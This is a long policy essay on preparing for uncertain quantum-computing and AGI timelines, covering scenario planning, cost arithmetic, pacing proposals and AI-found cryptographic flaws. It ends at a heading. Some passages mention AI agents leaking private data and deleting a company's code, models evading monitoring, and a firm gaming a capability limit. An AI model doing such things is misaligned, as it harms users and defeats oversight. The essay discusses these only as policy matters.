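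The last row is the riskiest, because retraining might not help if AI replaced many office workers at once. Sarma and colleagues warn that comparable new jobs might not appear in time. They also advise governments to base security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because they think being caught unprepared is far worse than building a testing team too early. So even a plan meant to work for many dates depends partly on which dates the planner considers plausible.

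RAND has run exercises to test how people would respond in practice. Girven, writing for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, reports 52 exercises based on nine crisis scenarios over about a year, with policymakers, researchers and industry leaders taking part. Each exercise lasted two hours, and together they took more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players per exercise.

In one scenario, which was run six times, China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have it already and asks Washington for help. Players repeatedly needed someone who could check the company's claim, an established way to work with AI developers, quick analysis of the threat and the ability to act fast. The need to check the claim supports the case for hiring technical experts now. But the organisers had written the scenario around an unverified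 claim, so players could be expected to want to verify it.

### Objections

The choice of scenarios can bias a plan. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once used 15 national scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed, and 12 of them involved terrorism. The UK Government's first set for AI, in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), had titles such as "AI Disappoints", "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "AI 'Wild West'". The Government Office for Science added a scenario called "Augmented Growth" in 2026, partly to give a more balanced picture. The Centre for Future Generations arranges its five scenarios by how fast AI advances and how few organisations control it. A ministry that used only those five could easily overlook international cooperation, which is one of the six uncertainties in the British scenarios.

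Scenarios can also be hard to change once officials have agreed on them. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) describes how the US armed services negotiated a shared set for defence planning. The process was so slow and expensive that nobody wanted to reopen it, and planners stopped considering anything the set had left out. Choosing the axes openly, as Mengesha and colleagues did, makes bias easier to spot but doesn't remove it. Regular revision also helps, but the two British sets were three years apart, which is a long time in AI.

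Another objection is that "robust" can mean vague or unaffordable. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, mainly concludes that governments must prepare for the full range of AI futures. Few would disagree, but no government could budget for that. Sarma and colleagues name specific investments but don't estimate their costs, which can change which plan is best. In the regret table, general capacity is the best choice partly because it costs only £10 billion. If it cost £20 billion, its largest regret would be £30 billion and the full programme would be the better choice.

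The hardest objection to answer is that planners who refuse to state probabilities use them anyway. Counting failures across 36 futures treats each future as equally important. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their pilot, since without explicit weights a type of crisis counts for more if the library contains more examples of it. They left the weights out because adding them would require the forecasting they were trying to avoid. The regret table also depends on the decision to include 2028 and 2050 but not 2100. A reasonable compromise is to make the first choice without probabilities and then publish the probability at which it would change, such as the 68 percent above. Readers can then see whether their own forecasts would lead to a different policy.

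### What these methods would add to quantum policy

Replacing vulnerable key establishment is already a robust policy for a ministry with long-lived secrets. RDM would not change that advice but would show officials how their deadlines might fail. In the example, running three years late adds nine failures to the 2035 policy and three to the 2030 policy, so a government that expects delays has more reason to choose the earlier date.

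Pathways would be most useful for ordinary signatures, where agencies have some time to wait for better products. An agency could set in advance the latest date it could start switching and still finish in time, and start sooner if a signpost appeared.

A list of needed capabilities would cover the case in which a quantum computer can break current cryptography before a government has finished replacing it. Someone would need the authority to declare old signatures invalid, and ministries would need another way to prove that an urgent order was genuine. They would also need to know which of their copied files an adversary could now read, and whom those files might endanger. A government can prepare for all of this without knowing the date, and it would need much of the same preparation if an ordinary hacker stole its signing keys.

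## The costs of preparing too early and too late

A government that prepares too early spends money before it has to, and may restrict a useful technology for no reason. A government that prepares too late suffers damage it could have prevented. Many people who advise governments on AI think the second mistake is so much worse that planners should assume an early date. Sarma and colleagues describe this as a common argument. It has three premises:

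1. The breakthrough may come soon.
2. Being unprepared would cost far more than preparing early.
3. Early preparation keeps most of its value if the breakthrough comes late.

If all three are true, a government should plan for early arrival even if it thinks late arrival is more likely. Suppose preparing costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss if the breakthrough comes early. Preparing is worth the money if the chance of early arrival is above 1 percent. But if the preparation also causes $20 billion of damage, for example by blocking useful research, the chance has to be above 21 percent.

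### The argument applied to encryption

The first premise is easy to accept for quantum computers, since even Gershteyn and Alber's cautious forecast gives a one-in-six chance of a CRQC by 2035.

OMB's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimates that moving priority federal systems to post-quantum cryptography will cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or roughly $650 million a year. A significant part of that would go toward replacing systems that cannot accept new algorithms. The estimate is a rough order of magnitude and excludes national security systems. The real cost may be higher because agencies now have to finish their priority systems by 2030 and 2031, and LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp (2025), in *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition*, considered even 2035 aggressive.

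The loss from being unprepared is much harder to estimate. OMB gives several reasons why it might be smaller than the worst case. Many systems change their keys often, so a CRQC would decrypt only a little stored data at a time. An adversary also has to guess which recordings are worth keeping, and OMB considers storage expensive, although research that Shaw cites describes it as cheap. OMB expects these obstacles only to slow an advanced adversary, and they offer no protection against forged signatures.

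The third premise holds well. Post-quantum cryptography does the same job as the encryption it replaces, so an agency that finishes switching ten years early still has working encryption. But it gives up the interest it could have earned on the money and the chance to buy better products later.

### When a one-year delay pays

An agency deciding whether to start now or next year can use ordinary expected-value arithmetic. Waiting pays only if

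$$S + V > \Delta p \times L$$

where $S$ is the money saved by spending it a year later, $V$ is the value of what the agency learns in that year, $\Delta p$ is the amount by which the delay raises the chance of harm, and $L$ is the loss that starting now would avoid.

This example assumes that the $7.1 billion migration takes seven years. Starting it at the end of 2027 instead of 2026 would save about $210 million at an assumed interest rate of 3 percent, and another $355 million if better products cut the cost by 5 percent. On the curve that Shaw fitted to the expert survey, the delay would raise from 15 to 19 percent the chance that a CRQC arrives before the work is finished. If that happens, forged signatures and disrupted services would cost $50 billion in today's money, a figure that is purely an assumption.

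| Assumption changed | Gain from waiting | Expected harm from waiting | Should the agency wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.57 billion | $2.00 billion | No |
| Loss is only $10 billion | $0.57 billion | $0.40 billion | Yes |
| Better products cut the cost by 30% | $2.34 billion | $2.00 billion | Yes |
| Delay adds 2.7 points, as in Gershteyn and Alber's forecast for 2035 to 2040 | $0.57 billion | $1.35 billion | No |
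| Delay adds 1 point | $0.57 billion | $0.50 billion | Yes |

Under the starting assumptions, waiting is worthwhile only if the avoidable loss is below about $14 billion. An official who can't put a figure on the loss may still be able to judge whether it exceeds that amount.

The table leaves out harvested data, which makes waiting look better than it is. With a one-year delay, messages sent in 2034 still use the old encryption. If they must stay secret for ten years, there is about a 60 percent chance that a CRQC will exist while they are still sensitive. If an adversary records them and protecting them is worth $1 billion, the delay adds $0.6 billion to the expected harm, enough by itself to cancel the gain from waiting.

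Delay can also cost money. In 2024, OMB reported that the government's security testing programme had more encryption products waiting than it could handle, and that the move to PQC would need far more testing capacity. An agency that starts late may face a longer queue.

### What a government could learn by waiting

Economists use real-options theory to study the value of waiting. They treat the freedom to postpone an investment like a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel showed that a firm may do best to delay an irreversible investment until the expected benefits are about twice the cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory in the book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

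Waiting is valuable in this way only if the investment is hard to reverse and new information could change the decision. PQC barely meets the second condition. A year of research might change the expected date of a CRQC by several years, but it is very unlikely to lead an agency to conclude that it never needs to replace its encryption.

A law that requires AI developers to get a licence meets both conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the law would cost the economy $6 billion, and that there is a 40 percent chance that AI models are as dangerous as its supporters fear, in which case it would prevent $20 billion of harm. Passing it now has an expected value of 0.4 × 20 − 6, or $2 billion, so it looks worthwhile.

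Suppose the government will know in a year whether the models are dangerous. Waiting has a 60 percent chance of avoiding an unnecessary $6 billion cost, for an average saving of $3.6 billion. It also has a 40 percent chance of leaving the country unprotected from dangerous models for a year. Waiting is therefore better if those models would cause less than $9 billion of harm in that year, even though the law already looks worth passing.

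Waiting works only if the government can act quickly once it has enough evidence, but a law like the EU's AI Act takes years to pass. A government can shorten that delay by drafting the law and training inspectors now, then passing the law only if the evidence supports it.

The same reasoning supports some research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US to fund technology that would let rival countries check, without seeing secret data, how each other's AI chips are being used. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on it. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, aren't sure slowing AI research would be wise. But if a future president wanted an agreement with China to do so, the two countries would need a way to verify it.

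### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for evidence of a technology's harm can make the harm harder to fix, as David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

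Quantum computing largely avoids the first half of this dilemma, because Shor showed that a quantum computer could break widely used encryption decades before anyone could build such a machine. The second half still applies, because RSA and elliptic curves are now in so many products that replacing them takes years. Crypto-agility, which means designing systems so that their encryption is easy to replace, is a way to avoid the same problem next time.

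Governments can do harm by regulating AI too early or too late. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives examples of rules that could go wrong if written too early. A law might label all AI used in hiring "high-risk", treating a program that only turns scanned forms into text the same as one that decides whom to reject. A law that recognises only fully automated and human decisions could also discourage companies from trying new kinds of human oversight. But if a government waits, developers may release powerful open models, which nobody can recall.

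Early rules can last a long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that the last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse see this as a reason to get good rules in place early, but a bad rule could last just as long.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A legislature could give a new AI rule an expiry date, so it lapses unless members vote to renew it. That would limit the damage from a mistaken rule, though companies might put off complying with one they expected to lapse.

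### The case for preparing early for AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, without human institutions speeding up to match. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a different and riskier course.

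An obvious reply is that governments can leave most of these problems to the superintelligent AI that will follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, for instance, extra money for searching by hand now will achieve little. But they think that governments should prepare now in three kinds of case:

- The danger comes before AI able to deal with it, as when a small group uses moderately advanced AI to seize power.
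- The preparation takes years, as with negotiating a treaty or training officials.
- People will agree to a rule only while nobody knows who will benefit from breaking it.

In the last case, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. The two countries could therefore agree in advance to share. Once one had won, it would no longer have a reason to agree. But the winner might break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such promises credible would be very hard. Their point about long preparations is stronger, because it relies only on how slowly institutions work.

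Chorev and Predd (2025) argue from past crises in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. American officials could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but they mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those forces might take. These examples include only disasters that happened, and a fair test would also count the dangers that governments prepared for and that never came. The argument still supports contingency planning well, because writing a plan costs little, but it gives weaker support to measures that are expensive from the start.

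### What early action on AI can cost

The first premise is hard to reject for AI, as it is for quantum computing, because some credible forecasters expect human-level AI within a couple of years. Whether the other two premises hold depends on which preparation a government is considering.

| | Replacing encryption with PQC | Building a team to test AI models | Requiring licences for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
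| Do experts agree that it reduces the harm? | Yes | Mostly | No |
| What is it worth if the breakthrough comes late? | It protects the same systems | It tests the models of the day | It may still prevent misuse, but keeps imposing costs |
| Whom does it restrict? | Almost nobody | Developers, slightly | Developers and their customers |

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) more easily meets the second premise, that preparation reduces the loss, because its users know what it protects against. Licensing AI models reduces the loss only if officials can tell which models are dangerous and can stop people from getting them elsewhere. If they can't, licensing may prevent only a small part of even an enormous disaster.

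Sarma and colleagues list drawbacks of early action that its supporters tend to overlook. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present ones. New rules require lawyers and paperwork, which large companies can afford more easily than start-ups can. Rules against open models may leave a few laboratories in control, and badly written rules can stop people from using AI for defence. Some researchers will drop projects, and nobody can count the discoveries they would have made. Officials may worry more about a disaster than about these scattered losses, because a disaster is vivid and easy to blame on someone.

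Encryption itself once faced such restrictions. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts how the US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages. Officials also proposed that every product include a way for the government to read users' messages, and investigated a programmer under an arms-export law. Court rulings and later executive-branch decisions reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

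Sarma and colleagues also warn that the asymmetry argument can justify almost any spending. If an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, any measure that reduces its chance by one in 10,000 is worth $1 billion. Nobody can measure such a small change, so an agency could defend dozens of billion-dollar programmes with the same claim.

A finance ministry could guard against this by making the programmes compete for a fixed budget and by adding up their claimed reductions in risk. If the total chance of the catastrophe is 1 percent, a hundred claimed reductions of 0.01 percentage points each would bring it to zero.

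Some measures are cheap enough to be worth funding even if the possible losses are smaller. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the US government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year. An $84 million budget would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion loss by 0.17 percentage points. Whether testing would reduce the risk that much is a matter of judgement, but the required reduction is small.

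### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did, because companies have to build products and reorganise work before a new ability has much effect. They think much of this debate is based on a mistaken view of AI. They don't claim that gradual change protects anyone from misuse, since an attacker can use a new ability without reorganising a company.

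They also reject expected-value calculations for AI risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Neither method works for AI catastrophes, so estimates of their probability are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. Officials may not even know whether a restriction would reduce or increase the danger. This is a good reason to distrust precise answers from the delay rule about AI, but officials can still use the rule to work out what they would have to believe for a delay to make sense.

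Narayanan and Kapoor instead want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Their proposals include:

- using AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals, schools and power grids
- paying security experts to report flaws
- screening orders for synthetic biological material
- protecting whistleblowers and setting up early-warning systems

Most of these would also help against ordinary criminals, so they would be useful however AI develops. The alternative, which they call nonproliferation, is to limit who can get powerful AI. They think that would gain a few months at most, because competitors soon catch up. It would also leave society exposed if someone leaked a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

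The two approaches sometimes conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models, which give more people the means to defend themselves, but they accept that open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They propose proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. That works for most policies, but not for the release of an open model, which cannot be undone.

Resilience is also hard to deliver. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is not known for doing this well. GAO found that most agencies left important systems out of their encryption inventories, which supports their point. A president can restrict a company much faster than a government can secure thousands of hospitals, so work on resilience needs to start early even if AI develops slowly.

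Governments can begin preparing before they settle the whole argument about where AI is heading. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports substantial agreement on near-term policy between two camps that disagree fundamentally on that question.

### Strategies that don't depend on a date

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a military strategy for the US. They worry that countries will race to build AGI because each expects the first to succeed to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The US would make its AI industry and infrastructure harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that an enemy would have less to gain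 from attacking. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

The strategy's aims are the same whenever AGI arrives, so planners don't have to choose a date. But its success might still depend on the timing, because new defences take years to build. A country that began in 2027 would be much better protected if AGI arrived in 2040 than if it arrived in 2029. Planners therefore still have to decide how fast to build.

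*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a similar case for the economy. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of business, with costs that reduce the technology's benefits. A country that handled them well could eventually overtake one that had developed advanced AI first. AI agents have already leaked private information and deleted a company's code. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies using AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Better safeguards would therefore start to help now, which makes them one of the easier kinds of AI preparation to justify.

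Fist and colleagues use the third premise to test new policies. A policy should be cheap or clearly useful even if the feared risk proves unlikely. It should also target only activities that could do serious and irreversible harm, and should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. Even so, people may disagree about which policies pass. One aim of Fist and colleagues is to extend the American lead over China, to gain time for managing the risks. China might respond by speeding up its own programme, which would intensify the race that worries Frelinger and Mueller.

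## How government action changes the date

The arrival date of a quantum computer or AGI, unlike that of an eclipse, depends on how much people spend on building it and on what governments allow. A government forecasting that date is therefore partly predicting its own decisions. If China responded to American AI policy by speeding up its own programme, for example, AGI might arrive sooner than anyone had forecast. The US National Security Agency has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

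### Forecasts that depend on a decision

A planner who has to choose between policies needs conditional forecasts, which estimate when a breakthrough will arrive if the government adopts a given policy. An unconditional forecast estimates the arrival date without assuming any particular policy.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to subsidise quantum computing, and a CRQC by the end of 2035 would cost it $50 billion. Two advisers both put the chance of a CRQC by then at 30 percent, and the chance that the government pays the subsidy at 50 percent. These figures are invented.

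| | Chance with subsidy | Chance without | Overall forecast | Expected loss the subsidy adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 40% | 20% | 30% | $10 billion |
| Second adviser | 31% | 29% | 30% | $1 billion |

Assuming the subsidy would bring science and industry $4 billion more than it costs, the government should pay it if the second adviser is right and refuse if the first is, so the forecast the advisers share doesn't help it decide.

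The planner also has to word the question carefully. Governments tend to fund technologies that already look promising, so an adviser might expect a subsidized technology to arrive earlier even if the money made no difference. One way to avoid this is to ask the adviser when the technology would arrive with and without a subsidy, supposing the government chose between the two by tossing a coin.

Sarma and colleagues think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts rarely show how a decision would affect the outcome. They recommend asking how a timeline would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. Few of the forecasts in earlier sections do this. Mosca and Piani's experts, for example, had to guess future funding as well as technical progress. The AI Futures Project does include a condition in its November forecast. It expects AI to replace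 the best human AI researchers in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

### Two quantum orders on one day

On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed both the order to speed up the move to PQC and a second order, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), to speed up quantum computing itself. The second order is meant to keep the US ahead in quantum technology and bring the technology into commercial use faster. It starts a national effort to develop a quantum computer large enough for new scientific discoveries and to deliver at least one to a Department of Energy site. The energy secretary has until 19 December 2026 to explore what the machine might cost and how long it would take. The Commerce Department must plan how to involve companies, possibly through advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone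 develops it.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Initiative* (2026), published a day later, set a target of 2028 for fault-tolerant machines with logical qubits in the low hundreds. The department plans to pay American companies up to $215 million for reaching milestones, according to Graham's *Energy launches quantum computer development competition* (2026). Defense One's *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use* (2026) reports that at the signing, Energy Secretary Chris Wright promised error-corrected quantum computing "during this administration", which ends in January 2029.

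Nextgov/FCW's *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future* (2026) calls the planned machine "cryptographically-relevant", but the order doesn't. The trade publication Quantum Computing Report reports a target of 150 to 250 logical qubits that can run 100,000 difficult operations. Google's smaller attack on elliptic curves needs at least about five times as many logical qubits and roughly a thousand times as many operations.

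But a scientific machine and a code-breaking one need much of the same engineering, and the government is paying for that too. In May 2026, the Department of Commerce (2026) signed letters of intent to give nine quantum companies $2.013 billion in return for minority stakes. IBM would get $1 billion and GlobalFoundries $375 million to build factories for quantum chips. The other seven, which build quantum computers, would share $638 million to work on problems such as high error rates. The letters are not final awards, although the department completed D-Wave's award in September. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a senior Democrat, called the plan illegal because Congress had provided the money for semiconductor research (Zoe Lofgren's office, *Ranking Member Lofgren Calls Out Trump Admin for Illegal Use*, 2026).

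Neither the order nor the Commerce announcement estimates how much sooner a CRQC would arrive as a result. The closest statement is a remark by Bill Frauenhofer, a Commerce official, that the awards would "enable multi-year acceleration of technology roadmaps". The order requires intelligence and defence officials to report every year on what larger commercial quantum computers mean for national security, including the move to PQC. The first report is due by June 2027.

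The earlier two-curve calculation gives a rough idea of how much federal money could change the date. On its starting assumptions, a code-breaking machine works in 2047. If federal money made machines double in size every 18 months instead of every two years, and that pace lasted, the date would move to about 2044. If the faster pace lasted only four years, the machine would arrive about one year earlier than 2047.

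If government action brought the quantum breakthrough forward by three years, priority systems would still have more safety margin than under the old deadlines, because agencies must now move key establishment on them to post-quantum cryptography by 2030 instead of 2035. Agencies' other systems would lose three years of margin, because their deadline is still 2035. The officials who write the yearly report could usefully check the 2035 deadline first.

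The innovation order could still be good for security. American agencies have most to fear from a foreign CRQC, and the order is meant to delay one by expanding a counterintelligence team and working with allies to keep key components from "countries of concern". It also creates a national centre for measuring what quantum computers can do, which should give officials earlier warning. But foreign laboratories can learn from published American research or steal designs. A planner would therefore want separate conditional forecasts for an American machine and a rival's, because the same policy might speed up American development and delay the rival's.

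### Proposals to slow AI down

The most prominent recent proposals for AI would delay it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI's behaviour well enough. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

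In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, but the proposal would cause little delay if each company could decide for itself that its safeguards were sufficient.

Pachocki suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of 10 means predicting the next word is on average as hard as guessing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI published its own figures, and Pachocki accepted that this would help competitors see where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

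Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the equivalent figures for Anthropic and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected to using this one as a limit, mainly because perplexity doesn't capture reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, models practise tasks and receive rewards. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Kaplan's examples, which use "loss", the logarithm of perplexity.

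| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan adds that a company could easily avoid the limit by making its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

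The first objection is convincing even though the scores are Anthropic's own, because the gap between models with the same loss is large. But Kaplan's alternatives would need tests, which quickly become too easy for models. One of the alternatives is the speed-up of AI research, which people in the industry measure poorly.

Anthropic has also delayed some of its own work. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and postponed pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones.

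On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). None of these is a limit on capability, so the compact could make AI safer without delaying it. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki have gone further and called for an international body that could slow development if necessary.

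### Whether rivals would continue

People who oppose a pause often argue that rivals would simply carry on. The argument has a simple mathematical form. If $T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n$ are the dates on which $n$ developers would reach AGI, the first AGI arrives at

$$T = \min(T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n)$$

Suppose three companies would reach AGI in January, April and December 2029. If only the leader pauses for a year, AGI arrives in April, a delay of three months. If the first two pause, it arrives in December, a delay of 11 months. The delay is a full year only if all three pause.

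OpenAI observes in its own proposal that competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, both of which keep developers going. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on the limits. An agreement would remove some of the pressure among the laboratories that joined, but it would not bind a foreign laboratory that stayed out, and members would still need a way to check one another's figures.

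The argument is weaker if the followers depend on the leader. A company that copies the leader's methods will slow down when the leader does, and one that plans to steal the leader's model weights will have to wait longer if the leader uses a pause to secure them. A pause that doesn't move the date much can still be worthwhile if it makes the leader's model safer.

### Would the US government build advanced AI itself?

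A government could also affect the date by joining the race. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated how likely the US government is to do so. They followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which participants discuss the question and can revise their estimates, and the organisers then combine the estimates without asking the group to agree.

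The question was about AIR-10, an AI system that lets leading researchers improve AI's algorithms ten times as fast. In principle, someone could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the system, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which teams had used it. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model. A law that only gave the government a copy would not count.

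Assuming AIR-10 first appears in the US by 2035, participants gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build it. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent.

| How the government might do it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lead a consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Hire a single private contractor | 9% |
| Build it in a government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalise a company partway through | 4% |
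| Compel a company by law | 3% |

Participants were very unsure, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent, and the discussion hardly changed their minds. The organisers had shown them 35 past American innovations, but these gave little guidance because the government's share depended on which kind of innovation they used for comparison. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects but only 23 percent of earlier advances in AI. With 11 participants and a range this wide, the result mainly shows that a planner shouldn't rule out either outcome.

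The workshop also asked who would build the system, but it did not ask whether a government project would make the system arrive sooner. To learn that, the organisers would have had to ask for two dates, one with a project and one without. The speed of AI progress could also affect whether there is a government project at all, since one of the main considerations was that AI might advance too quickly for the government to launch one in time.

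### Forecasts that change what they predict

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* warns that overconfident claims about an imminent government project could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Other countries might believe the claims and start their own projects, and the US might then feel it had to respond.

The best-known example of a partly self-fulfilling prediction comes from computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chip makers adopted "Moore's law" as a target. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps that showed suppliers what they would have to deliver and when, and a company that expected its rivals to keep up had to spend enough to do the same. The pace eventually slowed because of physical limits.

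The US Energy Department is using 2028 in a similar way. It asked SCAC, a committee that advises its science office, for a roadmap to "a concrete 2028 goal" for an error-corrected quantum computer. OpenAI also announced in October 2025 that it wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. It later softened this target to having AI do "a significant fraction" of its research alongside people. Planners should not count such targets as independent forecasts.

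Forecasts of early AGI can also attract investment. In the earlier formula for computing power, a thousandfold gap closes in 5 years if the largest training run grows fourfold a year, and in 4.3 years if it grows fivefold. If investors believed the forecasts and paid for the faster growth, the date would come about eight months sooner. Forecasts can also cause delays, and a belief in short timelines has already helped to produce one. Amodei called for a speed limit because he was concerned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without people.

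### How to tell whether a policy moved a date

If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, supporters of pacing could credit the limits, and sceptics could say the forecasts were always wrong. The date alone wouldn't show who was right, because nobody can know what would have happened without the limits.

To help estimate how government money changes the timeline, a government could collect predictions before its next round of quantum funding. It could split an expert panel at random, ask half for a timeline with the funding and the other half for a timeline without it, and publish both. The answers would show only what experts expect, so officials would then have to compare them with real milestones.

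Comparing the nine quantum companies that the government funded with other companies could help show whether funding speeds up progress. If IBM and most of the others in the nine beat the plans they published before May 2026, while Google and QuEra, which are not among the nine, only kept to theirs, the funding would be a likely cause. But the government may have picked companies that were already about to speed up, so a comparison with firms that narrowly missed an award would be more convincing.

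For AI, an effective limit should slow growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, and slow it more at companies that accepted the limit than elsewhere. Testers would need access to unreleased models, because a company that kept its best systems in-house would otherwise appear to have slowed down. Anthropic's postponed training run is a small test of the same kind. The postponement will have delayed progress if the company's next model comes out six weeks late and later models slip by as much, but not if the company buys more chips and catches up by the summer.

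## When the threat comes from an unexpected direction

Governments have based their schedules for replacing encryption on progress in quantum hardware. But in the second half of 2026, new warnings came from AI companies, whose models had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods. None of the quantum triggers suggested earlier would have detected this, because they all track progress towards a quantum computer.

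### HAWK

HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US post-quantum standard. In July 2026, Anthropic described an attack on it in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had developed the attack in 60 hours at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic described the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

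The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the bits cuts that work by far more than half. A scheme that fell from 128 bits to 64, for example, would take $2^{64}$ operations to break instead of $2^{128}$.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so withdrawing it caused users almost no disruption. If manufacturers had already built HAWK keys into satellites and smart meters, replacing them could have taken a decade. The case also makes a few years of expert review weaker evidence that a scheme is secure. But one success doesn't show how often AI will find such flaws. To estimate that, planners would also need to know which schemes AI models have attacked without success.

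### The published results on lattices

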